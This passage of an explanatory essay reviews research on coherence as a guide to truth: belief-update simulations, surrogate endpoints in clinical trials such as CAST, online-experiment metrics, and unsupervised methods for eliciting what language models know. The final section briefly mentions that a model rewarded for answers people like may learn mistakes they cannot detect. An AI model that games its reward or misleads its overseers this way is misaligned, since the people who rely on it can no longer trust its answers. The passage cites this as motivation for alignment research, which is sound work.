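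3. It keeps only sets in which every item of evidence makes its own claim more probable. It also holds the joint prior of the claims at a chosen value, from 0.1 to 0.9.
4. It picks the actual world at random from the worlds in which all the evidence is true. The set counts as true if every claim holds in that world.
5. It calculates the coherence of the set by four measures: the Glass-Olsson overlap, two measures that average overlaps within the set, and the Hartmann-Trpin measure.

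After 100 such sets, the computer calculates each measure's *AUC* ("area under the curve"), the probability that a randomly chosen true set is more coherent by that measure than a randomly chosen false one. If two true sets have coherences of 3 and 1.5, and three false sets have 2, 1 and 0.5, the true set is more coherent in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. A perfect measure would have an AUC of 1, and random guessing would give 0.5.

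Averaged over all set sizes and priors, the scores lay between roughly 0.56 and 0.72. Every measure did better than chance, but even at 0.72 a false set is more coherent than a true one in 28% of comparisons. With two to four claims, the measures did not differ significantly. With larger sets, the Hartmann-Trpin measure and one of the averaging measures scored higher than the others. For seven claims, the averaging measure needs 966 separate calculations and the Hartmann-Trpin measure needs one, which is a good practical reason to prefer the Hartmann-Trpin measure. Hartmann and Trpin left Shogenji's measure out of the simulation, so the results can't support their conclusion that their own measure is superior to it.

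I'd be misleading the reader to treat these scores as the success rate of coherence in ordinary life.

The simulated sets of claims are random, so they rarely resemble the stories people tell, such as a detective's theory in which every part supports the rest. When Hartmann and Trpin generated 10,000 random probability distributions over three claims, the claims all supported one another or all conflicted in only 2,400. The number fell to 227 with four claims, 9 with five, and 0 with six.

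### What the true evidence contributes

Hartmann and Trpin required true evidence because a fairy tale can also be perfectly coherent. Their result depends largely on this requirement. If they dropped it and drew the actual world in proportion to its probability, a set with a joint prior of 0.5 would be true half the time, however coherent it was. Since the simulation compares only sets with the same joint prior, every measure would then have an AUC of 0.5.

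The formula for reported claims shows how evidence changes this. Suppose two pairs of claims each have a joint prior of 0.3, and the probability that exactly one claim is false is 0.2 in the first pair and 0.6 in the second, so their overlaps are 0.6 and 0.33. If independent sources with x = 0.5 report the claims, the probability that both are true rises to 0.57 for the first, more coherent pair and 0.48 for the second. With worthless sources (x = 1), both probabilities stay at 0.3. Coherence affects the probabilities only when something outside the claims connects them to the facts, as Lewis thought about his witnesses.

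Even when there is true evidence for each claim in a set, the set's coherence is only weakly connected to its truth. Hartmann and Trpin illustrate their method with a set of three claims in ten worlds, which scores 1.66 on their measure of coherence, well above the neutral value of 1. Each claim is more probable given its own evidence, but only two of the ten worlds fit all three items of evidence, and the third claim is false in both. Anyone who considered all the evidence would know that the set was false, while someone who looked only at its coherence would be inclined to believe it. Hartmann and Trpin recommend using coherence when more direct evidence is unavailable. On their assumptions, it is useful to a person who lacks the evidence but has reason to think that it exists and is true.

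### Rejecting evidence that does not fit

So far the reasoner has only observed how coherent a set is. People also act on coherence, for example by dismissing a result that doesn't fit what they already believe. *Coherence as a Constraint on Scientific Inquiry* (Trpin and Justin, 2025) begins with two cases from physics.

In 2011, the OPERA experiment reported that neutrinos had travelled faster than light from CERN, near Geneva, to the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy. The result was well above the usual statistical threshold for a discovery, but most physicists suspected a mistake because it contradicted relativity. They were right, and the cause was a badly connected fibre-optic cable. *Coherence-Based Evidence Filtering*, an earlier paper by Justin and Trpin on the same model, contrasts this with the discovery of the Higgs boson, which physicists readily accepted on weaker statistical evidence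 because their theory had predicted it.

In the other case, which went badly, Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron with drops of oil in 1913. He used a wrong value for the viscosity of air, so his result was slightly off. Later experimenters often got better values but played them down because they disagreed with Millikan's, and it took decades to reach the correct figure.

Trpin and Justin built a model to find out when such caution helps. It uses a textbook example, the sprinkler network, whose four variables are clouds, rain, the sprinkler and wet grass. The sky is cloudy half the time. The probability of rain is 0.8 when it is cloudy and 0.2 when it is not, while the probability that the sprinkler is on is 0.1 when it is cloudy and 0.5 when it is not. The grass is nearly always wet if it has rained or the sprinkler has been on, and never wet otherwise.

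The agents know which variables affect which, but have to learn the probabilities. In each of 50 rounds, they receive 100 observations and use them to calculate new probabilities. Normal agents always adopt the new probabilities. Coherence agents find the most probable overall state under the old probabilities and under the new ones, then calculate how coherent each state is. If the new state is less coherent than the old one, they discard the evidence.

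The evidence can mislead in two ways. With *noise*, the computer flips a share of the observed values at random, so "rain" becomes "no rain" or the reverse. With *bias*, a share of the observations comes from a false version of the world. Trpin and Justin give the example of a sprinkler factory that wants people to think rain hardly wets the grass.

Trpin and Justin ran the model on the sprinkler network and on Asia, a network with eight variables. Agents with good starting beliefs began with each probability within 0.05 of the true value, and those with poor ones within 0.4. Trpin and Justin measure error by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between an agent's probabilities and the true ones, which is 0 if they agree. Someone who thinks a fair coin lands heads 75% of the time has an error of 0.14, and someone who thinks 90% has an error of 0.51. The table shows how much lower the coherence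 agents' error was after 50 rounds, with a minus sign where it was higher.

| Misleading evidence | Sprinkler, good start | Sprinkler, poor start | Asia, good start | Asia, poor start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% noise | 0.59 | 0.12 | 1.43 | 0.53 |
| 5% noise | 0.02 | −0.08 | 0.09 | −0.45 |
| 30% bias | 0.00 | −0.08 | −0.04 | −0.45 |
| 5% bias | −0.02 | −0.08 | −0.04 | −0.46 |

Rejecting incoherent evidence helps a great deal when noise is high and the agent already has accurate beliefs, because random errors make related things look unrelated. In the true sprinkler world, the most probable state (cloudy, raining, sprinkler off, grass wet) has a Shogenji coherence of 2.9. If the computer flips 30% of the values, the coherence of that state falls to about 1.2, so an agent with accurate beliefs refuses the update.

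The size of the benefit also depends on the comparison with normal agents, who take every observation at face value, a poor way to treat data with a 30% error rate. If the sprinkler is off 70% of the time, noisy records will show it off 58% of the time, and someone who knows the error rate can calculate the true 70% from the recorded 58%. Filtering by coherence is attractive mainly to a reasoner who suspects errors but can't estimate how common they are.

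Filtering almost never helped when some of the evidence was biased. Trpin and Justin think that it sometimes lets in biased evidence and keeps out accurate evidence, and they show one agent whose beliefs drifted away from the truth in this way. They deliberately made the biased source less coherent than the true one, so its coherence can't have attracted the agent. But their figures suggest that most of the loss occurs because agents that start with poor beliefs refuse good evidence, and that these agents would lose nearly as much without any bias. The loss is about the same whether 5% or 30% of the evidence is biased, and about the same again with 5% noise.

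Rudolf Carnap and I. J. Good defended the principle that we should take all the available evidence into account, which coherence agents violate. Trpin and Justin reply that the agents don't know which observations are evidence and which are errors, and that coherence is a fallible way to decide. But the neutrino case supports a milder policy than the one in their model. Physicists looked for a fault behind the OPERA result instead of discarding it, and they found one.

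### Groups that begin with a coherent falsehood

In *Coherentist Echo Chambers*, Justin and Trpin (2025) put the same kind of agent into groups of ten. Every agent starts with the beliefs of a misleading source and at first receives evidence only from that source. The source's share of the evidence then falls by one percentage point a round, so that from round 100 all the evidence is accurate. Agents who accept everything end up with accurate beliefs, but coherence agents mostly don't, even after another 200 rounds of accurate evidence.

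The agents' average final error was between 0.35 and 0.48 with Shogenji's measure, and between 0.52 and 0.71 with either of the other two. In most cases they ended up closer to the truth when every agent could talk to every other than when each could talk only to its neighbours. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen had described echo chambers as communities whose members learn to distrust outsiders, often because somebody intends it. In this model, the agents ignore an accurate source even though nobody manipulates them.

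Here the misleading source was designed to be more coherent than the truth on all three measures. Justin and Trpin defend this choice by pointing out that conspiracy theories often explain complicated events more neatly than the evidence does. They also say that the model should be run with a less coherent falsehood, which the agents might give up more easily. The earlier single-agent results suggest this too, since a biased source that was less coherent than the truth did only modest damage on the sprinkler network.

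The order in which people encounter coherence and evidence also matters. In *Coherence and correspondence in the network dynamics of belief suites*, Grim, Modell and colleagues (2017) simulated 50 agents, each with five beliefs represented by digits from 0 to 9. A set of beliefs is more coherent the closer its digits are to one another, and truer the closer they are to 9. Agents copy a neighbour's digit if it makes their own set more coherent. For one or two of the five beliefs, they also copy any digit closer to 9.

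| | One belief open to truth | Two beliefs open to truth |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence and truth operate from the start | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| Coherence operates alone for the first 100 rounds | 0.60 | 0.75 |

The table gives the average truth of the agents' final beliefs, on a scale where random digits score 0.5 and all nines score 1. When both pressures operate from the start, the pressure toward coherence spreads truth from two beliefs to the other three. If the agents have already settled into sets such as 33333, the same pressure keeps the false beliefs in place. One assumption of the model favors coherence, because a completely true set is always completely coherent, while real facts need not fit together so well.

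### Choosing evidence for its coherence

*Tracking the truth by selecting good data* (2026) simulates agents that try to learn which of several basic statements are true. At each step, an agent receives noisy signals about the statements and trusts the combination that makes its beliefs most coherent. When the signals were not too noisy, agents that used the Glass-Olsson overlap to measure coherence did better than agents that used any other measure in the study. Every measure became a less reliable guide to the truth as the signals got noisier.

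This seems compatible with Trpin and Justin's finding that coherence was most useful when noise was high, because they compared coherence agents with agents who believed everything, and noise hurts the second group far more. Their successful agents also started with nearly correct beliefs and only had to protect them. An agent who has to build its beliefs from the signals has no such starting point, and if most of the signals are wrong, the most coherent selection may be wrong too.

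Which measure works best also depends on how it is used. Hartmann and Trpin found that plain overlap was worse than their own measure at separating true sets from false ones. But overlap performed best when agents used coherence to select signals, and Shogenji's measure did the least harm in the echo chambers. A measure's AUC when an observer uses it to judge sets is therefore poor evidence of how well it will work for someone who acts on it.

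One reason is that coherence becomes a weaker sign of truth when agents use it to decide what to accept. In Hartmann and Trpin's simulation, the computer draws the claims without aiming for a high score, so a high score carries some information about truth. Trpin and Justin's agents never accept a less coherent state, so their coherence can't fall, whether or not their beliefs are becoming more accurate. If a batch of observations happens by luck to look more coherent than the real world, the agent accepts it and may then reject accurate evidence that doesn't match it. Small batches produce more such accidents, and the coherence filter did worse with them. With 30% bias and good starting beliefs on the sprinkler network, the filter made no difference when agents received 100 observations a round, but added 0.15 to their error when they received 20.

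## Clinical trials where the marker improved and patients did not

Medical researchers regularly improve a measure on purpose and then record what happens to the target, which is rarely possible outside simulations. A *surrogate endpoint* is a marker, such as blood pressure or tumour size, that a clinical trial measures in place of the outcome that matters to patients. Using one saves time, because blood pressure responds within weeks while a difference in deaths may take years to appear. Some trials record both the marker and the outcome, so they show whether a treatment that improved the marker also helped the patients.

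Randomised trials are a clean test because chance decides who gets the treatment. When doctors decide, the comparison is hard to interpret. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of patients with stable heart disease and an irregular heartbeat. Over three years, 9.1% of those on the drug flecainide died, compared with 19.3% of those on another class of drugs. The researchers had matched the two groups on recorded characteristics, but doctors may still have given flecainide to healthier patients for unrecorded reasons. Random assignment can't favour healthier patients, so a difference in deaths between randomised groups comes from the treatment or from chance, and statisticians can calculate how likely chance alone is to produce a difference that large.

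### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The best-known trial of this kind tested several drugs, including flecainide. In the 1980s, about 8 to 15% of people who recovered from a heart attack died within the next year, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*. Usually half of these deaths were sudden, presumably from a fatal disturbance of the heart's rhythm. Many survivors had extra beats that started in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) reports that these beats were associated with an almost fourfold increase in the risk of dying from heart problems. Doctors therefore hoped to prevent deaths by suppressing the beats.

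Three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed arrhythmias, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved all three for patients whose arrhythmias were life-threatening or caused severe symptoms. Eventually more than 200,000 Americans a year took them, although no trial had shown that they reduced deaths.

The trial began in 1987 and enrolled heart attack survivors who had at least six extra heartbeats an hour but few or no symptoms. The investigators first tried the drugs on each patient and kept only those in whom a drug reduced the extra beats by at least 80%, according to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*. By March 1989, 1,727 of 2,309 patients had passed this test and been randomly assigned to an active drug or a placebo, so a bad result could not mean that the drugs had failed to reduce the extra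 beats.

The organisers stopped the encainide and flecainide arms in April 1989, after patients had spent an average of ten months in the trial. The *Preliminary report* (1989) counted 56 deaths among 730 patients on the two drugs and 22 among 725 on placebo. Journal Watch (1991) gives the final totals as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
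|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

The death rate was 8.3% on the drugs and 3.5% on placebo, about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. A doctor with 20 such patients would have expected fewer than two deaths in ten months with the drugs and fewer than one without. Few doctors could have noticed that difference in their own practice, but the improvement in the marker was obvious on every recording.

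The investigators kept comparing moricizine with placebo in a second trial, CAST-II, and changed the entry rules to select patients at greater risk of serious arrhythmias. They stopped that trial early too, because too many patients on moricizine had died of heart problems in their first two weeks on the drug and a long-term benefit was unlikely (*The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, 1992).

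The investigators did not know why the drugs had killed people when they published their final results. Karakasis and colleagues give a likely explanation for flecainide. It slows electrical signals in heart muscle, and where the muscle is short of blood, a slowed signal can circle back and set off a dangerous rhythm. If so, the drug removed many minor disturbances but made a rare fatal one more likely. The trial doesn't show that suppressing extra beats is itself harmful, because the drugs also had other effects. Karakasis and colleagues accept the trial's result for patients who have recently had a heart attack, but argue that doctors wrongly extended it to nearly everyone with a damaged heart. They call the evidence for wider use preliminary.

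### The same marker with different treatments

Bone density was a similarly poor marker. Fleming and DeMets describe a four-year trial of sodium fluoride in 202 women with osteoporosis. Fluoride raised the density of the lower spine by 35%, but the women who took it had 72 fractures outside the spine, compared with 24 in the placebo group. They also had more new spinal fractures, 163 compared with 136. The researchers concluded that fluoride had made the bones denser but more brittle.

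For HIV, the preferred marker was the number of CD4 cells, the white blood cells that the virus destroys. In Fleming's review of 16 major trials, treatment significantly improved the CD4 count in 7 of the 8 trials where it delayed AIDS or death, and in 6 of the 8 where it did not. By Bayes's theorem, if a new treatment has a 50% chance of delaying AIDS or death, a significant improvement in the CD4 count raises that chance only to 54%.

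Concorde, one of the largest of these trials, gave 1,749 people with HIV but no symptoms the drug zidovudine either immediately or once they fell ill. Immediate treatment kept CD4 counts higher, but 95 people died in the immediate group, compared with 76 in the deferred group. If the groups were about the same size and the timing made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in six. Concorde is therefore good evidence that higher CD4 counts brought no visible benefit, but weak evidence that immediate treatment caused harm.

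A marker can also make a good treatment look useless. Interferon gamma reduced serious infections by 70% in children with a rare immune disorder. Doctors had expected it to work by improving the ability of the children's cells to kill bacteria, but it had no detectable effect on that ability. The researchers had first planned a trial too short to measure anything except such markers, and they would probably have abandoned the drug if they had kept to that plan.

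Blood pressure has a better record. In a large American trial, a treatment programme starting with diuretics (drugs that make the body shed salt and water) reduced deaths from all causes by 17% among patients with mildly raised blood pressure. A later trial in older people confirmed that low-dose diuretics improved survival and prevented strokes and heart attacks. Fleming and DeMets accept blood pressure as a reliable surrogate for these drugs, but warn that a new kind of drug could lower it and still cause harm in another way.

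Whether lower cholesterol is a good sign depends on what lowered it. Across 50 trials of older drugs, hormones and diets, cholesterol fell by an average of 10% and deaths from coronary heart disease by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24%, which left total deaths 1% higher. The statin simvastatin later reduced cholesterol by 25% and total deaths by 30% in a Scandinavian trial. Hormone therapy after the menopause also lowers cholesterol, but it increased heart disease in a large randomised trial.

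### A perfect correlation is not enough

Baker and Kramer (2003) show in *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* that choosing a marker more strongly correlated with the outcome may not prevent these failures, even if the correlation is perfect. Suppose higher numbers are better for both marker and outcome, and each patient's outcome equals the marker in the control group but the marker minus 3 in the treated group. The correlation is perfect within each group, yet a treatment that raises the average marker by less than 3 lowers the average outcome.

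| Group | Markers of three patients | Their outcomes | Average marker | Average outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 8, 10, 12 | 8, 10, 12 | 10 | 10 |
| Treated | 10, 12, 14 | 7, 9, 11 | 12 | 9 |

The marker and the outcome have a correlation of 1 within each group and 0.66 across all six patients. Yet the treatment raises the average marker by 2 and lowers the average outcome by 1. A doctor wants to know how the same patients would do under each treatment, but the within-group correlation describes how patients on the same treatment differ from one another.

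In this example the treatment subtracts a fixed amount from everyone's outcome. Baker and Kramer's graph shows a treatment that changes the slope of the line between marker and outcome, which can happen when the marker combines things of different importance. Adenomas are growths in the bowel, some of which turn into cancer. Suppose 40 of every 100 untreated people have one, and 4 of those growths are dangerous. A drug that prevented 20 of the harmless ones would halve the marker without preventing any cancer. Something similar happened in a trial of finasteride. Fewer men on the drug developed prostate cancer than on placebo, but a larger share of them had the aggressive kind.

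### Prentice's criteria

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out what a marker would need in order to replace the outcome. In the usual list, the treatment must affect both the marker and the outcome, the marker and the outcome must be associated, and the marker must capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. The last requirement does most of the work. It means that once we know a patient's marker, knowing the treatment tells us nothing more about the outcome:

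P(outcome | marker, treatment) = P(outcome | marker).

The six patients above do not meet this criterion, because a patient with a marker of 12 has an outcome of 12 without treatment and 9 with it. If the criterion held, treated and untreated patients would lie on the same line, and a treatment that raised the average marker would also raise the average outcome.

To check the criterion, researchers need outcomes from both groups, and by then they can see whether the treatment works. They also have to show that there is no difference, and a small trial can easily miss a real one. The result may not hold for the next drug either, as the history of cholesterol drugs shows.

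### The surrogate paradox

In *Criteria for surrogate end points*, Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) used the term *surrogate paradox* for cases where a treatment makes the outcome worse even though it improves the marker and a better marker improves the outcome. Positive effects, like positive correlations, are therefore not always transitive.

Yin, Liu and colleagues (2016) give the numbers for Chen and colleagues' example in *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities*. The numbers are invented, but the example is meant to represent drugs like flecainide. In the example, the drug affects survival only through the heartbeat. 30% of patients need a regular heartbeat to stay alive and the other 70% tolerate an irregular one, but doctors can't tell the two groups apart.

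| | Dependent patients | Tolerant patients | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular heartbeat without the drug | 98% | 2% | 31% |
| Regular heartbeat with the drug | 79% | 99% | 93% |
| Survival if every heartbeat were irregular | 0% | 98% | 69% |
| Survival if every heartbeat were regular | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Survival without the drug | 96.0% | 98.0% | 97.4% |
| Survival with the drug | 77.4% | 99.0% | 92.5% |

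The drug makes a regular heartbeat far more common, and a regular heartbeat raises average survival by 30 percentage points. If all patients were alike, we could multiply the two effects and predict that the drug would raise survival by 19 points. It lowers survival by 5 points instead, because nearly all the patients who gain a regular heartbeat hardly need it, and some patients who would die without one lose it.

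Prentice's criterion fails here too, even though the drug has no effect except through the marker. Among patients with an irregular heartbeat, 97% survive without the drug but only 10% with it, because those whose heartbeat is still irregular on the drug are mostly dependent patients. Randomisation makes the two groups alike only as wholes, so patients with the same marker can still differ between them. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* notes more generally that Prentice's model leaves out common causes of the marker and the outcome.

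*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) summarises three routes to the surrogate paradox that Tyler VanderWeele identified.

- The treatment may harm patients directly, in a way that bypasses the marker. This is the likeliest explanation of the deaths from flecainide.
- The marker and the outcome may go together because of a common cause. Patients with heart failure live longer if their hearts pump more blood, but partly because those hearts are less damaged. The drug milrinone made hearts pump more, and 29% of the patients who took it died, compared with 23% on placebo. If forcing a damaged heart to work harder shortens life, milrinone belongs here, though Fleming and DeMets say that such explanations are speculative.
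- The treatment may improve the marker in different people from those who benefit from a better marker, as in Chen and colleagues' example.

All three are forms of what Manheim and Garrabrant call causal failure. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* turns them into questions to ask about a proposed marker, and suggests trusting the marker more if the answer to each is "probably not". Those answers rest on judgement about the biology, and before 1989 many cardiologists might well have answered "probably not" about the extra beats.

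### What would rule the paradox out

*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions, from work by Parast and colleagues, that together exclude the paradox.

- In each group, patients with higher markers tend to have better outcomes.
- The treatment shifts the whole distribution of the marker upwards, so that at least as many treated as untreated patients exceed any given level.
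- At every level of the marker, treated patients do at least as well as untreated ones.

If treated patients had the same outcomes as untreated patients with the same marker level, they would do at least as well overall as the control group, because their markers are higher and higher markers go with better outcomes. In fact, treated patients do at least as well as untreated patients at every marker level, so the treatment can't make outcomes worse overall.

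A trial that records only the marker can show whether the marker's distribution shifted, and earlier studies can show how marker and outcome are related in untreated patients. But researchers can confirm that treated patients do as well as untreated ones at the same marker level only by following treated patients to the outcome, which the surrogate was supposed to make unnecessary. This condition fails in both the six patients and Chen and colleagues' example.

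Yin and colleagues looked for a condition that researchers can check without outcome data from the new treatment. They assume that the marker and the outcome are each either good or bad and that the treatment affects the outcome only through the marker. They prove that a good marker must improve the outcome, on average, by more than a threshold. Researchers can calculate this threshold from the marker in the new trial and from earlier data on untreated patients or those on standard treatment.

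Yin and colleagues applied this to a trial in which 4,733 people with diabetes received either intensive or standard treatment for blood pressure. After a year, systolic pressure averaged 119 mm Hg in the intensive group and 134 in the standard group. They estimated, with some rough assumptions, that normal blood pressure raises ten-year survival by 1.35 percentage points. It would have to raise survival by 69 points to rule out the paradox. With the estimate of 1.35, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 33 points to a gain of 17.

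So even for blood pressure, one of the best markers in medicine, an improvement doesn't guarantee that patients benefit. But the limits are wide because they allow for every possible population, including ones in which the treatment raises blood pressure in the people who most need it lowered. Yin and colleagues show that the data can't rule out such a population, but they don't show that it is likely.

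A treatment can also improve outcomes on average while harming some patients. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (Ma, Yin and colleagues, 2017) gives a hypothetical case in which the treatment never worsens anyone's marker, a better marker never worsens anyone's outcome, and Prentice's criterion holds. The treatment helps 26.5% of patients and harms 23.5%, so the share with a good outcome rises by 3 points.

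### Comparing effects across many trials

A single trial cannot establish that a marker will predict the next treatment's effect on the outcome, so statisticians analyze many trials together. For each trial they estimate the treatment's effects on the marker and on the outcome, then measure how well the first predicts the second across trials. They often report R², the share of the variation in effects on the outcome that is explained by effects on the marker. Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, call this relationship between effects trial-level surrogacy and distinguish it from the link between marker and outcome in individual patients.

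Some breast cancer patients take drugs before surgery, and in some of them the pathologist then finds no cancer left, which is called a complete response. In 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those with a complete response relapsed or died at less than half the rate of the others. But a treatment's effect on the complete response rate barely predicted its effect on relapse and death (R² = 0.03).

The other marker is the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies. In 8 trials of drugs for HER2-positive breast cancer, the treatments' effects on this marker predicted their effects on overall survival well, with an R² of 0.85 after the researchers left out one unusual trial. Using the marker saves years, because it takes about six years for a fifth of these patients to relapse or die, and about thirteen for a fifth to die.

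Buyse and colleagues suggest several reasons why complete response fails to predict outcomes at the trial level. Patients with less aggressive cancers may do better on both marker and outcome, whatever the treatment does. Doctors also use the marker to choose treatment. If they give stronger treatment after surgery to patients who still have cancer, the group with fewer complete responses gets more of it and may catch up, which makes the marker less predictive.

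New treatments can also make a validated marker out of date. In 10 trials in advanced colorectal cancer, the time until the disease worsened predicted treatment effects on survival almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.98. A later analysis of 22 trials found an R² of 0.46. Buyse and colleagues say this can happen when patients have more effective treatments available after their disease worsens.

Shafie Khorassani and colleagues point out that a treatment can improve the marker and harm patients even when R² is high, because the risk also depends on how large the effects are. Suppose the effects are normally distributed across trials, and the average effects on the marker and the outcome are each half a standard deviation above zero. If the two effects correlate at 0.9, about 6% of trials will improve the marker and harm patients. If the average effects are three standard deviations above zero,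 the figure is about 0.1%, even with a correlation of only 0.2.

Regulators accept some markers before anyone has validated them in this way. As of 2022, the FDA considered complete response in breast cancer "reasonably likely" to predict long-term benefit, so it granted accelerated approval based on that marker but required evidence of long-term benefit for full approval. Buyse and colleagues call this position defensible for clinical reasons but ambiguous, because the trials had not shown that the marker predicts a treatment's effect. The policy gives patients promising drugs sooner, but its safety depends on someone completing the later trials.

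### Short-term metrics in online experiments

Companies that test website changes on randomly chosen users have the same problem. They want to know whether people will still be using the site next year, but they decide within days or weeks, based on clicks and visits. Such metrics can mislead. Bing's queries and revenue rose when its search results were faulty.

One common remedy, the *surrogate index*, combines several short-term metrics into a prediction of the long-term outcome. It gives the right answer if the change affects the long-term outcome only through those metrics, which is also Prentice's main requirement. Using several metrics makes this more plausible but doesn't guarantee it.

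*PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) tested short-term metrics on 80 simulated experiments built from public data on advertising and video recommendations. Launch decisions based on the best metrics matched those based on the long-term outcome about 98% of the time. This is much weaker evidence for the metrics than it sounds, because the long-term outcome improved in all 50 advertising experiments and 29 of the 30 video experiments. A company that launched every change without looking at any metric would have done equally well.

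Amudala also found that in the video data, the metric pointed the wrong way for 68% of the user groups examined. But the calculation compares the metric in each group with the long-term effect on all users together. If a change put off one group and the metric correctly showed this, the calculation would count it as an error.

Real experiments at Netflix provide a better test. According to Amudala, researchers there compared predictions made after 14 days with results after 63 days in 200 experiments. The predictions were 95% consistent with the results, but the precision of launch decisions was 79%, so about one in five changes that looked worth launching after two weeks no longer did after nine. Even the 63-day result is a surrogate if Netflix's goal is to keep people subscribed for years.

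## Experiments that train or test language models on coherence and learned rewards

Netflix could wait nine weeks to check its two-week predictions. Developers of language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, sometimes have no later result to check against. They would like a model to answer questions that people can't, such as whether a very long program contains a hidden flaw, but the usual training methods don't ensure that the answers are true. A model that imitates people also imitates their misconceptions, and a model rewarded for answers people like may learn to make mistakes they can't detect. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed relying on coherence instead.

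Coherence is useful as a measure because researchers can compute it without knowing the right answers. They can see that a model has called the same program both safe and unsafe without checking the program for flaws. Researchers can also test directly whether coherence leads to truth by using questions whose answers they know, withholding those answers from the method, and then checking how many it got right.

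### Contrast-consistent search

Burns and colleagues suspected that a model might represent whether a statement is true even when it writes something false. Their method, *contrast-consistent search*, looks for this representation in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

1. Turn each question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
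2. Record the model's activations for both. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No", so that the method can't simply detect the last word.
3. Take a *probe*, a simple formula that turns activations into a probability that the statement is true. The model itself does not change.
4. Adjust the probe until its average loss over all the questions is as low as possible.

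If the probe gives the "Yes" statement a probability of p and the "No" statement a probability of q, the loss is

(p + q − 1)² + (the smaller of p and q)².

The left-hand part penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. A probe could avoid that penalty by assigning 0.5 to everything, so the other part penalises low confidence. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.05, two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25, and 1 and 0 give no loss.

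Across ten sets of questions and five models, the probes were right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for probes trained on the correct answers. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before the real one, one model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's stayed above 80%. Reversing every answer of a consistent probe doesn't change its loss, so the loss can't be used to tell which version is right. Burns and colleagues therefore scored each probe both ways and kept the better result.

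In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains the letter z. The probe gives 1 to the "yes" version of the question and 0 to the "no" version when the property is present, and the reverse when it is absent. A perfect score therefore does not guarantee that the probe tracks truth. The proof shows only that such probes exist, and which one the search finds depends on what stands out most in the activations.

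To test what the probes learn, Farquhar and colleagues gave a model film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added the word "Banana" or "Shed" to each at random. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, 50%, and many of them sorted the reviews perfectly by the added word. Similarly, when the text included the randomly assigned opinion of an expert called Alice, the probes learned to predict her opinion.

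Farquhar and colleagues also found similar predictions from a standard statistical method that finds the direction in which the activations differ most and ignores consistency. This suggests that consistency contributed little to the original success. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes sorting the activations into clusters and normalising each cluster separately, which should remove some distractions of this kind.

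### Internal coherence maximization

A statement and its negation give a method very little to work with. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, instead look for labels that fit together across thousands of examples. Their method, *internal coherence maximization*, gives a set of labels the score

α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions,

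where α is a weight that the researchers choose. To compute mutual predictability, they hide one label, show the model the other labelled examples, and take the logarithm of the probability it gives to the hidden label. They repeat this for every label and add up the results.

Suppose the examples are "honesty is more harmless than lying", "writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on its tests", and the reverse of each. Calling a claim and its reverse both true would be a contradiction, which leaves four ways to label the set without contradictions. One of them ranks honesty and correct code as more harmless, and another ranks lying and cheating as more harmless. The method prefers the first only because the model already associates honesty and correct code with harmlessness.

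With thousands of examples nobody can try every set of labels, so the method searches step by step.

1. Label a few examples at random, typically eight.
2. Pick an example, which may already have a label, and give it the label that the model finds most probable in the light of the others.
3. If the new label contradicts another one, try every consistent pair of labels for the two examples and keep the pair with the highest score.
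4. Keep the change if the total score rises. If it falls, keep the change only sometimes, and less often for larger falls and later in the search.

Wen and colleagues trained models on the resulting labels and compared them with models trained on labels from the benchmarks or from people. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Task | Internal coherence maximization | Benchmark or human labels | Contrast-consistent search |
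|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics | 77.0 | 78.1 | 67.0 |
| Recognising common misconceptions | 90.9 | 92.0 | 63.0 |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless answer | 68.0 | 65.5 (human) | 53.0 |
| Guessing the gender of a blog's author | 79.7 | 80.5 | – |

The results surprised the researchers, so they copied the data into a new file without the answers and ran the method again. One of them also reproduced the findings independently with different code. On the blog task, human annotators never contradicted themselves but were right only 60% of the time, so consistent answers can still often be wrong.

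The method can't find a concept that isn't salient in the model. Wen and colleagues invented a reader who prefers poems that mention the sun, and asked for the better of two poems. The labels were no better than chance, because nothing the model had learned about good poetry favored poems that mention the sun. Useless labels can also maximize the score. Without the penalty for contradictions, the search on the helpfulness task nearly always ended with the same label on every example, which makes each label perfectly predictable from the rest.

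### When coherence should lead to truth

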